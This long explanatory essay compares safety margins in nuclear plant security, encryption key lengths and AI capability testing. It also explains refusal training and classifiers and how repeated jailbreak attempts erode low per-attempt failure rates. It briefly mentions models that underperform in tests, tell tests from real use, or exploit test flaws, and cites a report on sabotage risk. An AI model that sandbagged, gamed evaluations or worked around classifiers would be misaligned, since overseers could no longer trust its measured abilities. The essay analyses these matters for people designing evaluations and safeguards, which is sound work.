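Engineers can calculate the load that breaks a beam, and cryptographers can calculate how much computation the known attacks require, but no formula gives the effort needed to get past guards. The NRC therefore stages mock attacks, called force-on-force inspections. A trained team tries to reach equipment whose loss could cause a radioactive release, with lasers in place of live fire. After 2004 the NRC planned to hold these inspections at each site every three years instead of every eight.

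By November 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspected 20 of the 65 sites and said they had generally performed well. The Government Accountability Office observed one inspection in which the site's ability to defend itself was "at best questionable". In two of the three exercises the mock attackers reached their targets, although problems with the exercise left it unclear whether the guards had stopped them first. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the NRC concluded after a second inspection that the defence was adequate.

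A typical inspection has only three exercises, so passing it is limited evidence that a site can stop an attack. If attackers had a 20% chance of succeeding each time, the site would still stop all three attacks about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The conditions also favoured the defenders. Sites had 8 to 12 weeks' notice, and in the exercises GAO watched, the attack usually began soon after the agreed period opened. Before one exercise, an employee's gestures during a safety check may have revealed the targets.

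The mock attackers also had to stay within the design basis threat. Success therefore shows that a plant can withstand the stated attacker, but not how much reserve it has against a stronger one. As a partial remedy, the commissioners had recently agreed to let a site that clearly succeeded in the first two exercises volunteer to face a stronger attacker in the third.

### Enemy states and airliners

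Plants do not have to be protected against an "enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". This exemption dates from 1967 and is now 10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*. NRC officials told GAO that it addressed the possibility of a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The newer licensing rules in Part 53 repeat the exemption in a section titled *Attacks and destructive acts*.

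The meaning of "or other person" was open to dispute. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued in 2003 that certain weapons in the draft would indicate that an attacker was an enemy of the United States, even if the attacker was a terrorist. NRC did not use the exemption to exclude al-Qaeda, and it explained in its 2007 rule that the exemption concerned attacks that typically only foreign armed forces could carry out.

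No private guard force could make an attack too expensive for a hostile state. Protection against states depends on the government's armed forces and on ensuring that a state would lose more than it gained by attacking.

The design basis threat also excludes attacks from the air, although the planners of the 11 September attacks had originally considered nuclear plants as targets. The commissioners regarded defence against such attacks as primarily the federal government's responsibility. In 2009 the NRC added 10 CFR 50.150, which requires designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large commercial aircraft hitting the plant. They must show that, with little action by operators, the core would stay cooled or the containment intact, and the spent fuel would stay cooled or its pool intact.

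The NRC treats this impact as beyond the design basis. Designers can therefore use realistic estimates instead of the cautious assumptions required for design-basis events, which leaves less margin for error. They must describe the protective features in their application, whereas investigators found no record of the method used in the World Trade Center's aircraft analysis. Operating reactors did not need a redesign. However, another 2009 rule required procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

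### Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized the Chernobyl site in Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion, and held it for about five weeks. On 4 March they captured Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, after fighting that set a training building on fire. An army of this size was far beyond what plant guards could be expected to stop.

Neither site has had a major radioactive release, partly because designers had provided reserves for accidents. By October 2025 Zaporizhzhia had lost all outside power ten times, and emergency diesel generators had kept the cooling pumps running. The tenth loss lasted a month. Designers usually expect engineers to restore power much sooner, but the fighting that cuts the lines also keeps repair crews away.

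The plant also had more time because its six reactors had stopped producing electricity in September 2022. A reactor's fuel gives off about 1% of full power as heat an hour after shutdown, but only roughly 0.05% a year later. The shutdown also helped after the Kakhovka dam was destroyed in June 2023 and the plant lost its main source of cooling water. A cooling pond and new wells could supply the idle reactors, but could not have supplied all six at full power.

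Drones have hit both sites. One struck the dome of a Zaporizhzhia reactor building in April 2024 and did only superficial damage. In February 2025 another pierced the steel arch over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor, which engineers had designed to withstand tornadoes and last 100 years. In December 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the arch had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, although its load-bearing structure had no lasting damage. In January 2026 attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid cut off Chernobyl's outside power again.

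The absence of a major release is weak evidence that a reactor could survive a determined military attack, because neither side appears to have tried to cause a release. Russia wanted to keep the Zaporizhzhia plant, and a release could have contaminated its own troops and territory. Terrorists who wanted to spread radioactive material would not have these reasons to avoid a release.

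## Encryption keys: a margin that holds against deliberate attack

Encryption takes the sender very little computation, yet it can make reading a message require more resources than even a hostile state has. Guards cannot give a nuclear plant that degree of protection against an attack by such a state.

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a string of bits (zeros and ones) that only the sender and the recipient know. The attacker may know everything else, including how the cipher works. If the cipher has no weakness, the attacker has to try one key after another until the message becomes readable. Cryptographers call this exhaustive search, and they choose keys long enough to make it impractical for any attacker.

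### Each added bit doubles the attacker's work

A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. The table gives the time needed to try them all at two rates. The slower is the rate of a machine built in 1998, and the faster is about 11 million times as high. On average, the attacker finds the right key in half the time shown.

| Key length | Number of keys | Time at 88 billion keys a second | Time at 10¹⁸ keys a second |
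|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 9.5 days | 0.07 seconds |
| 64 bits | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 years | 18 seconds |
| 80 bits | 10²⁴ | 435,000 years | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁰ years | 10¹³ years |
| 256 bits | 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁵⁸ years | 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

Even at the faster rate, trying every 128-bit key would take about 800 times the age of the universe. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001, does 10 rounds of scrambling with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore requires about 40% more computation from the user, but it multiplies the attacker's search by 2¹²⁸.

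The government's previous standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, had a 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine to search for such keys. Building it took less than a year and cost under $250,000. The machine found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. According to Rambus, a chip company that later bought one of the firms behind the machine, most of the money went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have been much cheaper. EFF (1999) announced that in January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary PCs together found the key to another test message in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

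The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson points out in *Too Much Crypto* (2019) that nobody has found a practical way to exploit the scrambling in DES. Its key was too short for the time it stayed in use. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years, the key length that attackers can search grows by one bit every two years. A 128-bit key, which is 72 bits longer than a DES key, would then last 144 years longer.

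These times are for an attacker who wants one particular key. An attacker who will accept anyone's key can check each trial against many intercepted messages at once, provided they all contain the same known passage. With a trillion (2⁴⁰) targets, the first success takes about a trillionth of the time. At 10¹⁸ trials a second, that is about 10 years instead of 10¹³ years.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2022) considers it feasible, though only on a large scale, to make 2⁹⁸ guesses against a trillion 128-bit AES keys and so break about a thousand of them. A 256-bit key removes this problem and needs only a little more computation. Aumasson sees little practical difference between the two lengths, because he thinks nobody will come close to trying all the possible keys of either.

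### Extra rounds of scrambling

A long key is useless if the attacker can work it out from patterns in the scrambled text. To hide such patterns, a cipher repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, several times. Cryptanalysts, who look for weaknesses in ciphers, usually begin with versions that have fewer rounds. Designers then use more rounds than anyone knows how to break, and call the difference the security margin.

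The table, based on Aumasson's review, shows how far the published attacks on AES with a 128-bit key had come by 2019.

| Rounds | Operations in the best attack |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 90,000 |
| 6 | 2⁴⁴, or 18 trillion |
| 7 | 2⁹⁹ |
| 10 (the full cipher) | 2¹²⁶ |

The attacks on five and six rounds are practical. The seven-round attack would need 2¹⁰⁰ bytes of storage, about 270 million times the capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2016. In theory, the attack on the full cipher takes a little over a quarter of the 2¹²⁸ operations of an exhaustive search, but Aumasson argues that it would take more work in practice. Practical attacks still stopped at six rounds in late 2025, according to Aumasson's *6 years after too much crypto* (2025).

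AES has 10 rounds and a theoretical attack reaches 7, a ratio of about 1.4. That would be a modest factor of safety for a beam, but the ratio of rounds greatly understates the ratio of computation needed. The sixth round multiplies the computation required by the best attack by about 190 million, and the seventh multiplies it again by 2⁵⁵, or 36 million billion.

### Whether ciphers have more rounds than they need

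Aumasson thinks that several standard designs have too many rounds. Designers start with a generous number so that nobody breaks their cipher during the competition to become a standard. Once the standard is settled, nobody has much reason to reduce the number, even after decades of failed attacks. His example is SHA-3, a standard hash function (a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file). Its designers raised it from 18 rounds to 24 in response to an attack that needed 2¹⁰²⁴ operations, more than any computer could ever perform.

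He proposed 9 rounds instead of 10 for AES with a 128-bit key, 10 instead of 24 for SHA-3, and 8 instead of 20 for Bernstein's ChaCha cipher. These cuts would make AES about 1.1 times as fast, SHA-3 2.4 times and ChaCha 2.5 times.

Other cryptographers want larger margins. In 2009, researchers published attacks on AES with 192-bit and 256-bit keys that work only if the attacker has messages encrypted under several keys related in a particular way. Software that chooses keys at random does not produce such related keys, but Bruce Schneier took the attacks as evidence that the margin was thinner than people had believed. He wrote that if someone can break n rounds of a cipher, designers should use two or three times as many. He suggested 16 rounds for AES with a 128-bit key and 28 with a 256-bit key.

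Bernstein (2025) still recommends 20 rounds for ChaCha unless speed forces a user down to 12 or 8, although nobody has published an attack on 8. Bernstein (2020) noticed that people interpreted the same paper on attacking ChaCha in opposite ways. The SHA-3 team took it as a sign that ChaCha's security is very hard to estimate, while Aumasson cited it in a talk to show that attacks "don't really get better". Bernstein asked how cryptographers could protect themselves against confirmation bias.

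Later results give some support to both sides. Between Aumasson's first paper and his review in 2025, the number of operations needed for the best attack on seven rounds of ChaCha fell from 2²³⁸ to 2¹⁴⁸. Aumasson counts this as a test passed, because the attack would also need an impossible 2¹²⁶ blocks of data. But a 2⁹⁰-fold reduction makes it hard to maintain that attacks on ChaCha have stopped improving.

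The case for fewer rounds is weak for AES, because Aumasson himself now says that dropping one brings no meaningful gain on modern hardware. The savings for SHA-3 and ChaCha are large enough to matter in some uses. But a mistake would be slow to correct, since past replacements of encryption methods have taken 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026).

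*Too Much Crypto explained*, which GPT-5.5 drafted and Aumasson heavily edited, compares excessive rounds to building every highway bridge to carry a fleet of aircraft carriers. The comparison suits key length better than rounds, because engineers have records of the traffic on a bridge, whereas spare rounds protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### How SIKE lost its margin in one weekend

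AES works only if both sides already share a key. Public-key systems let strangers agree on one over an open line. They rely on mathematical operations that are easy to do but hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers, which an attacker would have to recover from the product. The mathematical structure of these operations gives attackers more to exploit than a scrambling procedure like AES does.

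RSA, a public-key system from 1978, depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. Its inventors thought a 664-bit number would leave a margin of safety against future developments. In the next ten years mathematicians devised several better factoring methods, one of which was eventually used to factor a 768-bit number, as Costello recounts in *The Case for SIKE*. In slides, Regenscheid (2026) of NIST rates a 3,072-bit RSA key as equal in strength to a 128-bit key for a cipher like AES.

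Costello was on the team that designed SIKE, a public-key system they hoped would resist quantum computers. It relied on a problem about elliptic curves that two mathematicians had proposed in 2011. By 2021 the best known attack was a general search method, and the designers had already shortened their keys because the original estimates of the computation it required were too low. One group of researchers found that even the shorter keys left a "wide security margin" and proposed cutting them further.

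On 5 July 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's competition for new standards. Less than four weeks later, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to recover its secret keys on an ordinary computer. The table compares this attack with the earlier search method, using Costello's estimates for an attacker with 2⁶⁴ units of storage. The times come from *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022).

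| Length of the prime number in SIKE | Operations in the best attack known in 2021 | Time for the 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 434 bits | 2¹³³ | Under 1 hour |
| 503 bits | 2¹⁵⁸ | About 2 hours |
| 610 bits | 2¹⁹⁹ | About 8 hours |
| 751 bits | 2²⁵¹ | About 20 hours |

The largest version takes 2¹¹⁸ times as much work to break as the smallest with the old attack, but only about 20 times as long with the new one. If the trend continued, the new attack would break a version with a prime twice as long as the largest version's in about five weeks. Castryck and Decru later reduced the time needed to break the smallest version to ten minutes on a single processor core.

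The old estimates measured the difficulty of the underlying problem. But two people using SIKE also send each other extra points on their curves, and Castryck and Decru's attack combined these points with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The margin protected only against the attack that the designers had considered.

Bernstein had said in 2020 that SIKE scared him because it was so new. Costello replied that the age of a problem matters less than how long the best attack on it has gone without improvement, which for SIKE was ten years. Those ten years turned out to be a poor guide to its security, perhaps because few people had been looking for better attacks. Costello thought that far more people understood the mathematics of the rival systems. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* reports that a second group found an attack independently, so the break did not depend on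 one exceptional insight. The SIKE team now states on NIST's website that the system is insecure and that nobody should use it.

### Quantum computers and the new standards

A quantum computer would also threaten RSA through a new method of attack rather than faster guessing. Elkhatib et al. (2024) explain that Shor's algorithm, a quantum procedure, completely breaks the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve systems. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so doubling the length makes the attack only about eight times as long.

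Ciphers such as AES face a weaker threat from Grover's algorithm, which searches 2ⁿ keys in about 2^(n/2) steps. A 256-bit key would still require about 2¹²⁸ steps. A 128-bit key would require about 2⁶⁴, which would take nearly 600 years on a machine that ran a billion steps a second. Because the speedup from using many machines grows only with the square root of their number, a million of them would be a thousand times faster and would still need about seven months.

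Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break RSA, but an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists. If an agency takes ten years from 2026 to replace its encryption, and its records must stay secret for 25 years, the old encryption has to withstand every attack invented before 2061.

In August 2024, NIST published its first three standards designed to resist quantum computers (NIST, 2024). On 27 October 2026, it issued the final plan for the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will deprecate the vulnerable public-key methods after 2030, which means people may still use them at their own risk. It will disallow them after 2035, but AES can remain in use. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that the deprecation covers RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved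 size, so switching to a longer key of the same kind does not avoid it.

The most sensitive federal systems have earlier deadlines under an executive order of June 2026. They must adopt quantum-resistant methods of agreeing on keys by the end of 2030, and quantum-resistant digital signatures, which prove who issued a document or software update, by the end of 2031. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that the work extends to software libraries, hardware and network protocols. The new methods also take more space. In Regenscheid's comparison, a signature from one of the new standards is 2,420 bytes long, compared with 384 for RSA.

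After SIKE, it would be unwise to assume that the new methods have no undiscovered weakness. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which relies on a different mathematical problem, as a backup to its main new method for agreeing on keys. The plan also permits hybrids that combine an old method with a new one, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*. An attacker has to break both methods, just as two pumps in parallel must both fail before the flow stops. A hybrid of SIKE and an elliptic-curve system would still have protected its messages from ordinary computers after SIKE was broken in 2022.

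### What the margin depends on

AES will probably remain too hard for any attacker with limited resources to break for as long as it is in use. One reason is that a longer key exponentially increases the attacker's work but not the defender's, whereas a thicker wall costs the defender money too.

The second reason is that cryptanalysts have searched for better attacks on AES in public since 1998. Even when they can't break the full cipher, they publish attacks on versions with fewer rounds. Aumasson considers these attacks good news for the designers, because they show that skilled people have tried. A cipher with no published attacks worries him more, since perhaps nobody has looked. Public research can't reveal what intelligence agencies have found in secret, but it makes an undiscovered easy attack less likely.

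Designers can also estimate how much computing power an attacker might have. Aumasson bases his estimate on the computers that maintain the digital currency Bitcoin, which at the time performed about 2⁷⁴ hash calculations every ten minutes, some 30 times the rate of 10¹⁸ a second. They would need roughly 300 billion years for 2¹²⁸ calculations. A government with a million times as much computing power would still need about 300,000 years. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for the safeguards of an AI model.

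### Ways around the cipher

Attackers who cannot break the cipher look for the key. A 128-bit key offers little protection if a program derives it from a password of eight lower-case letters. There are only 209 billion such passwords, and the machine that broke DES could have tried them all in under three seconds if testing each password took no longer than testing a DES key.

Attackers can also get keys through software flaws. Aumasson thinks the device on which someone reads his paper almost certainly has a flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Buying knowledge of such a flaw costs far less than performing 2⁹⁰ computations, and exploiting it would expose every key on the device, regardless of length. Even products made to protect keys have had serious bugs. Chips made by Infineon, for example, generated RSA keys that attackers could work out. An attacker might also bribe an employee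 who has the key, or trick one into revealing it.

If the cheapest of these routes costs $100,000, a longer key will not raise the attack cost above that. Aumasson says attackers have almost never compromised a real system by breaking a modern cipher or hash function. One exception is the Flame malware, whose makers exploited a weakness in MD5, an old hash function.

Strong encryption still makes spying more expensive. Someone who taps a cable can copy millions of messages without touching anyone's computer, but can't read them without the keys. Stealing the keys usually means breaking into one device or company after another, and each theft costs money and may alert the victim.

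## Safety margins on the measured capabilities of AI models

As long as a model cannot give dangerous help, its developer does not have to rely on safeguards to stop it from doing so. Developers therefore test their models for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and try to act before the measured ability reaches the level they judge dangerous. The gap between the measured ability and that level is the capability margin.

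While this margin lasts, the attacker's skill matters less, because a jailbreak (an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should prevent) cannot extract an ability the model lacks.

It is hard to know what an AI model can do. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety arguments in aviation and nuclear power rely on precise specifications and mostly stay valid until the next design change. An AI model has no full specification. Its developers discover its abilities after training, and these abilities can change with the wording of a request, with further training or with the software around the model.

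### What companies and the EU have promised

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, proposed company policies of this kind in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve. Anthropic (2023) published one of the earliest, promising to detect warning signs before a model needed stricter precautions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing if those precautions were not ready in time.

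Anthropic's margin was a factor of six in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. The tests had to give warning before a model came within a sixfold increase of the dangerous level. If the company repeated the tests after every fourfold increase, a model that barely passed one round would still be a factor of 1.5 below that level at the next.

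To use such a buffer, testers must know which score today predicts a dangerous score at six times the compute. Suppose a model's success rate on weapons-related tasks rises by 10 percentage points with each doubling of effective compute, and a rate of 60% is dangerous. Six times the compute is about 2.6 doublings, so the warning threshold should be 34%. But if the success rate stays near zero and then jumps, earlier scores won't predict the jump.

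Anthropic could not make this prediction. In an October 2024 review on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. The new version of the policy dropped the figure because, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary precautions if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

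The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no numerical margin either. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including whether they have crossed its thresholds and whether their benefits justify the risks. The policy also describes the safety arguments that every developer should be able to make at each threshold, but Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards if other developers do not. It commits to delaying its most capable models mainly if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but it weakens the margin, because development no longer necessarily stops when the margin is used up. Version 3.4, in force since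 July 2026, has the same main parts.

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations", which it planned to run often enough to be warned before a model reached a critical level. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), uses an alert threshold that is meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company can test more often or adjust the threshold if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added lower "tracked" levels in some domains for risks that are significant but less severe.

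If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may update the alert threshold. This makes sense if the test turned out to be too easy. But a company in a hurry to release a model could also change the threshold just to clear the alert, and because the framework gives no figures, outsiders cannot easily tell why a threshold was changed.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Under the framework, OpenAI treats a model as "High" in a risk category if the company cannot rule that level out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes treating the model as High for hacking ability as a precaution. The margin therefore grows with the uncertainty. Suppose the High level corresponds to a score of 50 and a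 model scores 35. The model stays below High if its score could be wrong by 10 points, but counts as High if the score could be wrong by 20.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several other companies also released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that does this is relying on the safeguards, rather than the capability margin, to protect against that danger.

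The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the AI Act, released on 10 July 2025, includes a safety margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code define measurable risk levels based mainly on a model's capabilities, then decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

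The margin must allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that miss some of what it can do, and people circumventing its safeguards. Before releasing a model, the company must explain its margins to the EU's AI Office and describe the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", whereas building codes specify how much reserve to add for snow.

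### How long a margin lasts

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Suppose that a model able to do 40-hour tasks would be dangerous and that the best model can do 10-hour tasks. The margin is a factor of four, or two doublings, so at this rate it lasts 178 days, about six months. In general, a margin of factor M lasts

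T × log₂ M

where T is the doubling time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months, and METR's own series gives about 196 days if it starts in 2019.

| Margin | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 13 months | 21 months |
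| 100 times | 19 months | 27 months | 43 months |

A larger margin adds little time. Raising it from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 gains just under ten months at the fastest rate. Encryption keys must also withstand exponentially growing computing power, but their designers can easily add bits, while an AI developer can widen a capability margin only by building a less capable model or acting earlier.

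None of the companies' rules define a margin in hours of work, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. The ability to help with a biological weapon may grow faster or more slowly than the ability to do software tasks. The table therefore illustrates how margins behave, but it can't be used to predict when a particular model will become dangerous.

The doubling time also describes progress across successive models, so a released model does not become more capable just because a rival trains a better one. Developers can use the trend to decide how often to test new models. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a developer that tests monthly needs a safety factor of only about 1.3 to cover progress between tests, while one that tests yearly needs a factor of 17. Frequent testing can therefore replace much of the margin. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed up to six months of accumulated improvements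 between full assessments, which would use up a factor of four if they followed METR's trend.

The developer also needs time to respond. If it tests monthly but takes six months to build the safeguards that the next level requires, the warning has to come seven months early, and the necessary factor rises to about 5. The Future of Life Institute's text of the Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached so far.

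### Abilities that the tests did not bring out

A test measures a model together with the instructions, tools and computing time that the testers give it. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, can change the result a great deal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of reasoning, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles and passes on the model's moves. It scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

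The puzzles are harmless, but the same gap in a test of dangerous abilities would exceed most safety margins. If the dangerous level were 80%, a developer using only the standard harness would calculate a margin of 17 points when the model was already 20 points over the limit. The lower score is still useful for comparing models on equal terms, which is how the foundation uses it, but a safety margin has to be calculated from the higher score.

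Much simpler methods also raise scores. Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. If a model succeeds in 10% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in ten tries 65% of the time. An attacker gets the full benefit only if they can recognise which attempt is right. They can easily check whether a program breaks into a computer, but it is much harder to check instructions that someone would have to try out in a laboratory.

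Users look for methods that give better results, and one user's discovery can spread to everyone else, so their improvements don't cancel out as random errors would. The danger therefore depends on the best result anyone can get. Suppose the scores that different users can get from a model follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 10,000 users would then score about 59% on average, while a developer whose own testers are typical users would measure 40%.

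Google DeepMind says its tests for dangerous abilities must be conservative because others may put significantly more effort into bringing out those abilities than it puts into assessing them. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to work harder at that than it does.

Under its first policy, Anthropic counted a model as having a dangerous ability if techniques costing less than 1% of its training cost could bring that ability out. For a model that cost $500 million to train, this would cover techniques costing up to $5 million, which is more than most lone attackers could afford but well within the means of a state. The 2024 version replaced the 1% figure with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. That is a better principle, since an attacker's budget doesn't depend on what the developer spent on training, but it is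 harder for an outsider to check.

The margin needed for users' discoveries depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model when users find a new method. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can keep a copy. The margin then has to cover every improvement that people make for as long as the copies are worth using.

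### Errors in the measurement

A margin works well against the part of a test's error that comes from chance. Suppose a model is dangerous if it can do 50% of tasks of a certain kind, and the test has 100 such tasks. The standard deviation of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. A developer that acts when the score reaches 40% will miss a model whose true rate is 50% about one time in fifty. Acting at 35% reduces this to about one in a thousand. With 400 tasks, the standard deviation halves, and even a threshold of 40% misses fewer than 1 in 30,000 such models. The distance from the threshold to the dangerous rate, measured in standard deviations, plays the same role as the reliability index of a beam.

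Adding more tasks does not correct a doubtful rule for scoring them. In a June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how cheating was scored. METR did not consider the figures robust. They differ by a factor of 24, so a fourfold margin would not cover the difference. This gap is more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress even at 89 days per doubling.

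It is hard to say which figure a developer should use. A model that exploits a flaw in a test has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success may exaggerate its ability. Counting it as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have managed the task without the exploit, and finding loopholes is useful to an attacker. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the developer would have to take the high figure seriously unless it could show that the figure was wrong.

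When a model performs below its ability in a test, repeating the test cannot remove the resulting error. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

Tests also tend to become less informative as models approach a threshold, which is when developers most need them. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

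### What could give the margins a size

Even a rough capability margin is worth having. Testing costs little compared with training, and a model far below the dangerous level needs few restrictions that would get in the way of honest users. The margin covers ordinary test error and gives the developer time to prepare safeguards. If the margin triggers a warning too early, the main drawbacks are some unnecessary safeguards and a delay. For example, the model may refuse a biologist's harmless questions, but the developer can correct this later.

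Data could be a better basis than judgement for the size of the margin. American engineers derived their 1980 load factors from statistics on loads and materials, and developers could collect similar records. They could test each model at release and again a year later, using the best methods found in the meantime. Suppose the scores of past models had risen by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A margin of 16 points would then be enough for about 98% of models, provided the gains followed a bell curve and new models behaved like old ones.

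The Code already tells companies to consider the past accuracy of similar assessments. It also requires them, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators could do the later tests, and the AI Office could compare the results with the margins the companies had reported.

Such a record would show only how hard people had tried so far. Attackers might try much harder once a model could really help them, so developers also need to state what kind of attacker the margin is for, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for power plants. A testing team could work with the same money, time and skill as that attacker, and whatever extra ability it drew out of the model would set the allowance for elicitation. The nuclear case suggests having someone other than the developer choose the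 attacker, because a weaker attacker makes the rule easier to meet.

A harder problem is that developers describe the dangerous level in words, while tests produce scores. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. A margin of 10 points on a test means little if nobody knows whether the weapons threshold corresponds to a score of 50% or 80%.

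Studies of human uplift, which compare how far people get with and without a model's help, can connect scores to real danger. The Code lists them among its examples of suitable tests. But they take time, especially when novices have to do laboratory work. At 89 days per doubling, the newest models will be two doublings ahead of the ones tested by the end of a six-month study.

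## Refusal training and classifiers under deliberate attack

Once a model may be able to give dangerous help, its developer has to prevent it, usually with refusal training and classifiers. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples until it declines to answer questions such as how to make a nerve agent. A classifier is a separate program, usually another language model, that scores how likely a conversation is to be harmful. An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

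The system blocks a conversation if its score passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks, but it also blocks more homework questions from chemistry students.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generates example requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers train the classifiers on these and on many reworded and translated versions. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

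### What a low failure rate leaves out

The behavioural margin is how far a model's safeguards exceed what was needed to pass its tests. A developer might measure it by the share of harmful prompts in a fixed test set that get through, or by how many hours experts can attack the system without success.

The share of prompts that get through is the chance of success for someone who picks one prompt at random from the test set and tries it once. An attacker can keep trying, so the table gives the chance of at least one success over repeated attempts, assuming that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

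| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Making a safeguard fail a tenth as often only forces an attacker to try ten times as many prompts, whereas adding ten bits to an encryption key multiplies the attacker's work by about a thousand.

Real attempts are not independent. A prompt that has failed will often fail again, which helps the defender. But attackers learn from their failures and can reuse a method that works, whereas the prompts in a test set, like snow on a roof, do not change in response to the defence.

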